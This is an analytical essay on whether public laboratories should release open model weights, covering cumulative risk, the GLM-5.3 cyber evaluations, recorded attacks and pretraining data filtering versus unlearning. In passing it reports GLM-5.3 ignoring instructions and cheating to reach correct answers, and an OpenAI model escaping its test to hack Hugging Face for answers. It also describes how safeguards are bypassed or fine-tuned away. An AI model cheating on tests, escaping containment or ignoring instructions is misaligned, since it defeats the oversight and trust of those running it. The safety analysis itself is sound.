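The argument applies to benefits as well as harms. If a city can already download an equally good model from Moonshot or Amazon, it gains less from a public one. Advocates can answer that a public model offers things the others lack, such as published training data, an irrevocable licence or better support for a small language. Those are good answers, but they support publishing a model that is less capable than the best ones already available to download, and such a model adds little risk.

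### How small additions accumulate

If every developer compares its model only with the latest open release, each can truthfully report a small added risk while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem in their own approach and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

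Epoch AI's index shows how this can happen. The table lists five open-weight models, each scoring higher than the one before. The last column gives the range that probably contains the true score.

| Model | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
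| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

No model gained more than 3.6 points on its predecessor, and every gain was within the margin of error, so each developer could have said its release made no measurable difference. Yet the whole series gained 9.4 points in eleven months, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the ranges of the first and last models do not overlap. The index measures general ability rather than danger, but small gains can add up in the same way on a test of dangerous abilities.

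One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. A public laboratory could compare its model with the best model available for download when someone last judged the total risk acceptable, and update that baseline only after a new judgement. Another remedy is an absolute limit, such as OpenAI's High level, above which the laboratory would withhold a model even if releasing it added little risk. But once other developers have published models above the limit, withholding a similar public model does not protect anyone from the models already published.

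Successive releases can add up to greater risk only if the new models equal or exceed the best model already available for download. Publishing any number of clearly weaker models cannot raise the capability available to attackers. A funder can therefore accept the argument that better models are already public when the new model trails the best of them by well more than the margin of error, and distrust it when the two are roughly level.

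### A 70B public model behind existing downloads

Suppose a public university has trained a 70B model and has to decide whether to publish the weights. The model is two years behind the best closed models, which is about how far behind one company that works with Apertus placed the first version of Apertus.

The measurement starts with who might misuse the model. A well-funded group has little use for it. The attacker in the gpt-oss study could spend more than a million dollars on hostile training, and someone with that budget would start from Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. A fraudster with two gaming cards is a more realistic case. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1,400 GB, so the fraudster can't run Kimi K3 at home. The fair baseline is therefore the best existing model that fits on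 the same two cards.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, the fraudster can already run a model about a year ahead of the university's. Defences such as spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments already have to cope with those better models.

The university should look for evidence of added risk where its model might be unusually good. If it trained the model for a small language, the model may write more convincing scam messages in that language than any other model that runs on two gaming cards. Specialised training data could give it a similar lead in a scientific field. The university should also check running costs. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek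 got less far. A cheap model can add risk because attackers can afford many more attempts.

These checks need not cost much. The university can run the same tests on its model, a copy of that model with the refusals removed, and two or three existing downloadable models. If its model does worse on every test, as it probably will, the marginal risk is close to zero and the university has little reason to withhold the weights. If its model does better in the small language, the university can warn banks and the police before release, and compare the remaining risk with the benefit to people who speak the language. The university will be least certain about how much others could improve the model later, but they could improve the better models too.

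### A capstone model that would lead them

Suppose governments have built the capstone, and it is one month behind the best closed models. The best existing downloadable model is three months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in December 2026. Publishing the capstone would give everyone its abilities two months before they could expect a downloadable model that good from anyone else.

The laboratory has to assess each threat separately, because the added risk may differ. For cyberattacks on companies, the existing risk includes what criminals can already do with the leading open-weights models. Kimi K3 could already complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in one attempt out of ten. For biology, the laboratory must find out how much these models already help a novice, which no public study has settled.

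Existing defences matter more here than in the university's case. People can already use closed models as capable as the capstone, but only with safeguards in place. The laboratory should measure how often those safeguards fail, because release would remove even the ones that work.

A public laboratory then needs to run a full worst-case test, with specialists and a budget comparable to those of the most capable likely attacker. OpenAI had its own advanced training methods, but a public laboratory may need help from AISI or CAISI. The laboratory should also give Kimi K3.1 Pro the same hostile training, which OpenAI did not do with its rivals' models. Otherwise it would be comparing its own model after hostile training with an ordinary version of Kimi.

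To judge how easily defenders could respond, the laboratory has to ask what they would have done with the two months. Software companies could use the time to repair flaws that the capstone finds, but two months is very little time to improve defences against a new disease.

The remaining uncertainty is whether a rival will really arrive in two months. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that nobody else publishes a comparable model for two years. The expected time for which the release makes the ability available when it otherwise would not have been is:

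0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 24 = 6.4 months

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the unlikely case contributes 4.8 of the 6.4 months. A laboratory that plans only for the most likely outcome would underestimate the added exposure by more than two thirds.

The estimated added risk can still be low for one threat and high for another. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the same hostile training, helps a novice with biology as much as the capstone does, release adds little biological risk, although the total may already be too high. If the capstone can also break into well-defended networks and no model already available for download can, that ability alone could justify hosting the capstone before releasing its weights.

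## Checking the record of attacks and defence

Testing a model before release shows what it could do for an attacker, but not whether attackers will use it or whether defenders will gain as much from it. GLM-5.3 is the best case for checking both. Several outside groups have tested its hacking ability, Anthropic found it close to a model that the company had withheld from the public, and anyone has been able to download the weights for more than three months.

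### GLM-5.3 from announcement to rebuttal

Selected security partners tried GLM-5.3 during a two-week delay after its announcement on 14 August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

The weights reached Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. The German site gives 217 GB as the minimum for running the model, which is too much for a gaming computer but would fit on two rented H200 processors. It adds that the licence is not the permissive MIT licence, which matters to a company but can be ignored by a criminal.

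Two weeks is a short head start for defenders. In Commey's formula, a two-week delay succeeds about 9% of the time if defenders need five months on average and attackers find substitutes at the starting-case rate. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, had already given defenders more time. Fasano and colleagues say the organisations with access used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

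CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and ranked it above all earlier open-weight models in cyber ability. According to *GLM-5.3* by the hosting company Donweb, CAISI put the model about four months behind the best American ones. Barry measured a longer lag of six to seven months.

Anthropic's report followed on 29 September and concentrated on exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to make software do something its owner would not allow. According to Donweb's summary, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small. Z.ai's own score of 54.4% on this benchmark is much higher because it also counts progress through the earlier stages of an attack.

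On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic also paired GLM-5.3 with a human expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's time, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This result is more worrying than the benchmark scores because nobody had told the model where to look and no fix yet existed.

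Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, depending on the method. The same methods did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Donweb notes that the simulation ran no code, so it measured the model's willingness to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded.

Later tests by other groups support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls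 this Irregular's strongest result yet for an openly available model.

In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored Irregular's instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it sometimes cheated to get the right answer. Defenders should consider this before letting the model work unsupervised on live systems.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to the warnings on 6 October, 39 days after the release of the weights. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had caused alarm about Mythos, but saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the Mythos weights in April. He expected more incidents, but thought the result would look "more like an acceleration than a step change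 in risk". He repeats the main passage of this reply in a later post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

### What each party stands to gain

Z.ai sells AI services and has shareholders to satisfy. When a company delays a model because it is too good at hacking, it also advertises how capable the model is. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that by late June Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% from their January listing in Hong Kong, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. They fell 3.6% on the day GLM-5.3 was announced.

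A report that a free rival has weak safeguards and Claude has strong ones helps Anthropic's business. On the other side of the debate, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Nvidia makes the processors that people need to run open models.

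Lambert's interests favour the same side as Nvidia's, but are smaller. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) advertises group subscriptions to his newsletter and his new paper on open training methods. CAISI and the Japanese institute have no model to sell, although CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. Their results are therefore the best reason to believe Anthropic about the model's ability. They don't settle the dispute with Lambert, who accepts that the ability is real but questions the harm.

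### Recorded attacks and the models behind them

In the week GLM-5.3 was announced, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios says the attackers used "open-source AI agents". An agent here is software that gives a model tools and a series of tasks, and open-source agent software can run a closed model just as well as an open-weight one. Axios does not name the model, so its report does not show that open weights played any part. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public in any case.

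In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

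This is the clearest official evidence that attackers are using open models, and the rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3. But the centre does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so the timing cannot show how much of the rise would have happened without open weights.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows how an early record can mislead. When the company disclosed it on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker's agents ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. The attacker turned out to be the OpenAI model that had escaped from its test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model was looking for the test answers in a Hugging Face database. It would have been wrong to blame open weights in July, even though an attack of this kind seemed to fit them well.

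People began to call October "Black October" after a run of serious software flaws was disclosed that month, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab. The disclosures were mostly reports of flaws, so they don't show how many attacks succeeded. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

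| Event in 2026 | What is known about the model | Evidence about open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Closed OpenAI model | None of harm |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, August | Open-source agent software, model not named | Unclear |
| Rise in attacks seen by the UK, from September | Open models or resold access | Some use, share unknown |
| PHP flaws, October | Closed models used by researchers | None of harm |

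Publicly documented AI attacks have mostly involved closed models, as Lambert pointed out in his October reply, but the record may reflect who can see attacks more than which models attackers prefer.

### What a host's logs reveal

Joshua Saxe, a security writer, explained why in June, shortly after the release of GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that attackers who used the best hosted models took a serious risk. They had to keep opening false accounts and persuade the model to help, and the host recorded everything they typed. If the host or the police later discovered the attackers, those records could reveal their methods, aims and targets. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no such records with a developer.

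Hosts can also publish what they find, and Anthropic has described several criminal campaigns that used its models. Nobody can write such a report about a model running on a criminal's rented server. If attackers used closed and open models equally often, and investigators identified the model in 20% of the closed cases and 1% of the open ones, the public record would contain twenty attacks attributed to closed models for every one attributed to an open model. These percentages are invented, but a gap in the same direction is very likely.

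Attackers run less risk of discovery if they buy resold access, as some of those described in the UK account did. The host can still see the requests, learn from them and close the account, but because the account belongs to somebody else, the host may not find out who sent them. Saxe's argument is therefore strongest for patient, well-organised attackers who care about secrecy, and weaker for those who will accept losing an account every few days.

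Saxe expected an underground market to form around open models, in which criminals would rent each other access to the models, as they already do with stolen passwords. Each gang would then not need its own costly hardware. The market would also create a new kind of host, which the police could try to infiltrate or shut down.

He thinks it is too late to keep such models from attackers, so instead of limits on open release he wants defenders to have the best models quickly, even if some attackers also get hosted access to them. He objected strongly to the restrictions on Mythos because it ran on servers where Anthropic's staff could watch for misuse. A June column on Lawfare, an American site about law and security, likewise calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should strengthen their own systems and those of companies. Both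 arguments concern what to do after a capable open model exists, whereas a public laboratory deciding whether to release the first such model can still choose to withhold it.

### How much silence can show

A lack of known GLM-5.3 attacks is evidence of safety only to the extent that attacks would have become known. Suppose that the model had in fact made 10 serious attacks possible by 6 October. For one of these to enter the public record as a GLM-5.3 attack, the victim has to notice it, somebody has to publish an account, and investigators have to identify the model. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance for each attack is:

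q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

If the attacks come to light independently of one another, the chance that none of the 10 does so is:

(1 − 0.02)^10 = 0.82

Silence was therefore likely even in this harmful case. Someone who initially thought 10 attacks and no attacks were equally likely should lower the probability of 10 attacks only from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 1), or about 45%.

The numbers are again invented, but the example shows what would make silence more informative. If investigators could always identify the model, q would be 20%, and the same 39 days of silence would lower the probability to about 10%. Even with q at the original 2%, a full year of silence would lower the probability to 13%, because there would be about 94 attacks at the same rate. Requiring companies to report serious attacks, including what they know about the model, would do more to settle this dispute than another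 benchmark.

Harm can also come well after release. Criminals need time to obtain hardware and build tools around a new model, and a victim may not discover a break-in for months. A flaw alone is rarely enough for an attack. Lambert cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal with the same page would still have to attract victims to it before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

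Defenders use the delay to repair flaws while attackers are still organising, so some of the harm that now seems likely will never happen. Lambert expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to rise steeply and then level off.

A lack of reports is much better evidence against a disaster than against ordinary crime. If hospitals, banks and power companies had failed in large numbers in September, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. Lambert was replying to predictions of this kind. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. GLM-5.3 gave criminals a fairly similar ability, and no such disaster followed in the first weeks. That counts against the most alarming forecasts of immediate collapse, but hardly at all against forecasts of a steady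 rise in fraud, theft and spying.

On 30 October, after the disclosures and a suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he is not a security expert. He also doubted that "fine" had been the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works, but still thinks people will cope.

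### Defenders who use the same models

Open models have already helped defenders find flaws. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on real software and counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The flaws were in software including operating systems, browser engines and network software, and some were about 40 years old. SC Media says 1,097 were of medium to high severity, while Axios says more than 1,000 were high or critical. The difference matters because attackers can often do little with a medium-severity flaw on its own.

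Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. This could help volunteers who were not among Anthropic's selected defenders. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. The count of 2,436 flaws found does not show how many were repaired, how many of the repairs were installed, or how many attacks were prevented.

The Hugging Face break-in is a better example of defensive use because the defenders tried closed models first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacking agents carried out many thousands of small actions over a weekend, and that the security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The team sent parts of the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. DeepLearning.AI's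 article identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the order of events, work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

Better safeguards could have solved part of this problem. A provider could check in advance that a security team is genuine, then let it submit material that would otherwise be blocked. But the provider would still receive the data, and a company under attack may not want to send its passwords to anyone. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

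Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to tell this story, but it concedes that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A small charity or town council without the hardware to run GLM-5.2 would benefit more from a public computing centre that hosts an open-weight model and accepts confidential logs than from being able to download the model.

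### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed a letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Lambert's Interconnects AI, but not Anthropic. Most of the letter is about competition, lower costs and American leadership.

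The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as their attackers', and that many independent teams will find and repair more flaws than a few companies can. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that when people rely on a handful of models, one failure affects a great many users. They ask governments to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

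The Hugging Face case supports the claim that defenders sometimes need weights of their own, but it doesn't show that everyone else must have them on the same day. A laboratory could share a model with hospitals, software maintainers and security teams before publishing it, as Z.ai did very briefly. The letter does not compare open release with a wider programme of this kind.

The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for most technology, since a government can see what goes wrong and then correct it. But open weights cannot be recalled once released, so a funder who waits for proof of harm will often be able to decide only about the next model.

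Support for the letter did not always extend to the most capable models. OpenAI signed it, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills were at or near the best available. OpenAI has published open-weight models but earns its money mainly from closed ones, so openness below the frontier suits it. Elizabeth Seger, who helped to state the proliferation objection in 2023, also sees a strong case for open models. Now at the Tony Blair Institute, she calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for them. This argument concerns who controls AI, and it can hold even if open release makes cyberattacks somewhat worse.

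### Whether Apertus helps defenders or attackers

The dispute extended to public AI in October. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports hopes that open models such as Apertus will help defend against faster and more autonomous attacks, and concerns that criminals can exploit the same abilities.

The current version of Apertus probably matters little to attackers or defenders trying to find and exploit flaws. The first version was well behind the best models, and version 1.5 is still not among them. A skilled attacker would choose GLM-5.3 instead, as would a defender looking for the same flaws.

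Apertus is more useful for routine defensive work on sensitive data. A canton could run it on a modest server to summarise security alerts or sort suspicious emails in German, French and Italian, without sending anything to a foreign company. Some public bodies may also be unwilling to use a Chinese model, however well it scores. Apertus could still make scams in small languages more convincing, but a language such as Romansh has few speakers to target.

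This could change if the Swiss team trained a later version for security work. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. A public laboratory that wants to help defenders should expect a similar result. It would have to test the retrained model for added risk before publishing it, because the safety record of the earlier Apertus would no longer apply.

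## Building safeguards that survive release

A public laboratory that worries about a dangerous ability can try to build the model so that the ability is missing from the weights, or at least hard to restore. If this works, it answers part of the proliferation objection while still allowing the laboratory to release the model.

### Why the usual safeguards fail

A host's filters and monitoring run on its servers, so they don't come with downloaded weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a filter published alongside the weights can still help against accidents and misuse by unskilled people, and gives companies that build products a starting point. Such a filter would help a school running a public model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal, who would leave it off.

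Refusal training is released with the weights, but its effect is shallow. During pretraining, a model learns chemistry, biology and programming, whatever their possible uses. Refusal training then teaches it to withhold some of that knowledge, which stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the result a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. Tampering only has to undo the refusal training, which takes far less work than teaching the abilities from scratch.

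Unlearning methods go further and try to damage the knowledge itself after pretraining, while sparing everything else the model knows. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said of this research that "it hasn't been going so well". Casper and colleagues found that these defences hold up much less well when other people test them than their inventors report. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. Methods that lasted longer usually made the model much worse overall.

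Part of the gap comes from narrow testing. A defence can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another, and results depend on how carefully the tester sets up the attack. Researchers measure resistance in steps, tokens, computing power or effort, which makes their claims hard to compare.

Testing what a model knows before anyone attacks it is also a poor way to judge a safeguard. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared an unlearning method with its own method on models of 521 million weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The unlearned model did slightly worse on medical questions, so it looked safer, but it needed only a tenth as much further training as the other model to regain a normal grasp of medical text. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

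### Removing hazardous text before training

With filtering, the developer finds and deletes hazardous material in the training text before training, so the model never learns from it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

A keyword search takes little computing power but is crude, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in farming advice and school textbooks. A classifier, here a small model trained to judge whether a text is hazardous, is more accurate but needs much more computing power per document. O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter that uses both. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained few enough of these terms to pass without further checks. The classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples,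 estimated the probability that each remaining document was hazardous and rejected those above a threshold. Running the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The threshold is hard to set because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It deletes 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91% of what it deletes is harmless, and 50 hazardous documents still get through. A stricter threshold would catch some of those 50 but would also delete more ordinary science.

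Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this waste by deleting passages instead of whole documents. They also used medicine as the stand-in, with models of up to 1.8 billion weights. After document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. After passage filtering, it did only as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. This effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone planning a larger model. Performance in biology, the closest neighbouring subject, fell slightly.

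Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, a model filtered by passage refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and did not become noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. Some researchers had expected a model that knows nothing about a subject to be bad at refusing questions about it. The model filtered by whole documents did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

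Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can pick up abusive language or a willingness to help with crime almost anywhere in the data. Models trained without toxic text have not been reliably harder to misuse. Even for knowledge, success may depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues note that a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to work out why some work and others don't.

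### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The best-known test of filtering came from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, so that the models differed mainly in the filtering. One was trained on unfiltered text. The most strongly filtered model used only the keyword search, which deleted 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a short final phase with more specialised text. Another version added the classifier in the final phase, which reduced deletions there to 4.96%.

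The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy for dangerous biology. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a second version of the test, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They showed no loss of general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense, although the researchers caution that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

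The team then trained the models further on relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly wore away the other safeguards, did not restore the filtered knowledge. A hospital could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally undoing this safeguard.

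The barrier is low in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the text could be the harder part. Earlier researchers had spent more than $200,000 on the harmless questions and documents behind such tests, and assembling dangerous material would probably take more expertise.

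Filtering failed when users could supply the missing information at the time of use. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding an unlearning method prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team also trained the model further.

A search tool could supply the missing information in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a tool could read the source directly, so the model would add little. But a model can also explain and combine what it finds. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, so a filtered model with a search tool may still be less useful to an attacker than a model that already has the knowledge. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

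### When the missing data is easy to find

Protein models show how much the effectiveness of data filtering depends on the filtered data being scarce. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with up to 3 billion weights, on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse with viral proteins and left them about as good with others. But the missing sequences are in public databases. Training the largest model on them cost $47 to $79 in computing and restored its ability to predict viral sequences.

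Filtering was harder to undo in larger models, so it might hold up better in much larger ones. The researchers also found that a model learned little about an excluded family of viruses from the families that remained. Restricting access to new data on a few dangerous families could therefore make a filter more durable.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to raise the cost of restoration by another route. Jaggi helps to lead Apertus, so this work comes from inside a public AI project. Their method filters the training text and then uses the most medical of the deleted documents as counterexamples. Once every 50 steps, the program reverses the usual adjustment of the weights on a batch of these documents:

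new w = old w + η × (∂E/∂w)

Using a plus sign instead of the usual minus makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text it took to bring models with about a billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered model.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
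| Passage filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with counterexamples | 2.09 million | 20 times |

A twentyfold gain is impressive for such a simple change, and it came with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about twenty novels' worth of text, or 0.01% of the model's original training data. These figures aren't comparable with those from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested larger models on factual questions rather than on predicting medical articles. Neither study's safeguard would stop a well-equipped attacker who has the right text.

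### What a fully open project gives away

Full openness is the best way to let outsiders check a filter. They can search the published text for hazardous documents that the filter missed. They can also rerun the filter to see whether it deleted harmless work, such as public health advice in a minority language. Commercial developers allow much less checking. AISI says that some report filtering their training data, but details of their methods and how well they work are not public.

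A program that recognises hazardous text can also be used to find it. Apertus and many other open models draw on public text collections. If such a project publishes its filter, anyone with the original collection can work out what the filter deleted. Even without the filter, they can compare the original with the published training data. Either way they get a collection of the removed documents, which O'Brien and colleagues hoped an attacker would struggle to assemble. That collection would be much more useful to an attacker if the filter were a precise classifier than if it were a crude keyword filter, which would remove mostly harmless documents.

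Full openness also lets another developer train an unfiltered version of the model. This is a smaller worry, because pretraining is expensive and an attacker can often download a comparable unfiltered model for free. For the same reason, filtering matters most for a model like the capstone, which would be more capable than those already available.

Researchers have made different choices about what to release. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, filtering code and training collections but withheld the deleted documents as a precaution. They had started from a public collection, so others could still rebuild the deleted set, though it would be inconvenient. Maiwald and colleagues described which groups of viruses they had excluded but withheld the model weights, the data and the code for further training. A rule that excludes every virus of a certain type reveals little about which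 facts are dangerous, but it also removes much useful information.

The table compares the main options for a project that starts from public text.

| What the project publishes | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, filter and deleted text | Every decision | A ready-made collection |
| Training data and filter | What the filter missed and what it deletes | The means to rebuild the collection |
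| Training data and general rules | What the filter missed | A list of deletions, by comparison with the source |
| General rules only | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| General rules, with an auditor holding the rest | Whatever the auditor reports | Almost nothing, unless the auditor leaks |

Publishing the rules while withholding the deleted text is therefore a weak compromise if the training data is also public. A two-stage filter allows a better one. The project could publish every document that the keyword search did not flag (more than 90% of them in *Deep Ignorance*) and give an auditor all the flagged documents, including those the classifier later approved. An outsider comparing the published data with the source would learn only which documents contained certain keywords. The project would share the classifier's more revealing judgements only with the auditor, who could report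 how many documents the classifier wrongly removed and how many it wrongly kept. Novelists could still search most of the data for their books.

This would make the model somewhat less open, because outsiders could no longer see all the text it learned from. Ordinary filtering doesn't raise that problem by itself, since deleted text is not training data and a model can be fully open without it. But in Glarou and Jaggi's method the deleted documents play a part in training, so a project that used the method on dangerous biology would have to publish those documents or ask its funder for an exception.

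*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping sensitive knowledge in a detachable part of the model. During training, small extra modules absorb much of what the model learns from sensitive subjects such as virology. The developer can delete a module before publishing the weights and let vetted researchers use the complete model on a server. In tests with up to 5 billion weights, deletion worked about as well as filtering the training data. When half the training text had no subject label, deletion worked better than filtering. It left the model with as much knowledge of the sensitive subjects as a normal model has 60% of the way through training, while filtering left as much as a normal model has at 85%. But the developer would then have a complete model with the dangerous ability and would have to protect it from theft.

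### Whether filtering can work for cyber skills

A model can write letters, translate documents and debug software without specialised knowledge of virology, so a developer can filter that subject out with tolerable losses. But Glarou and Jaggi's largest model also got somewhat worse at biology, and a public health institute might want the knowledge that the filter removes.

Hacking has no such clear boundary. Someone looking for a flaw in a program reads unfamiliar code, works out how it will handle unexpected input and spots the programmer's mistakes. Ordinary programmers do the same every day, and a model that couldn't would be a poor coding assistant. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) uses coding to illustrate the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

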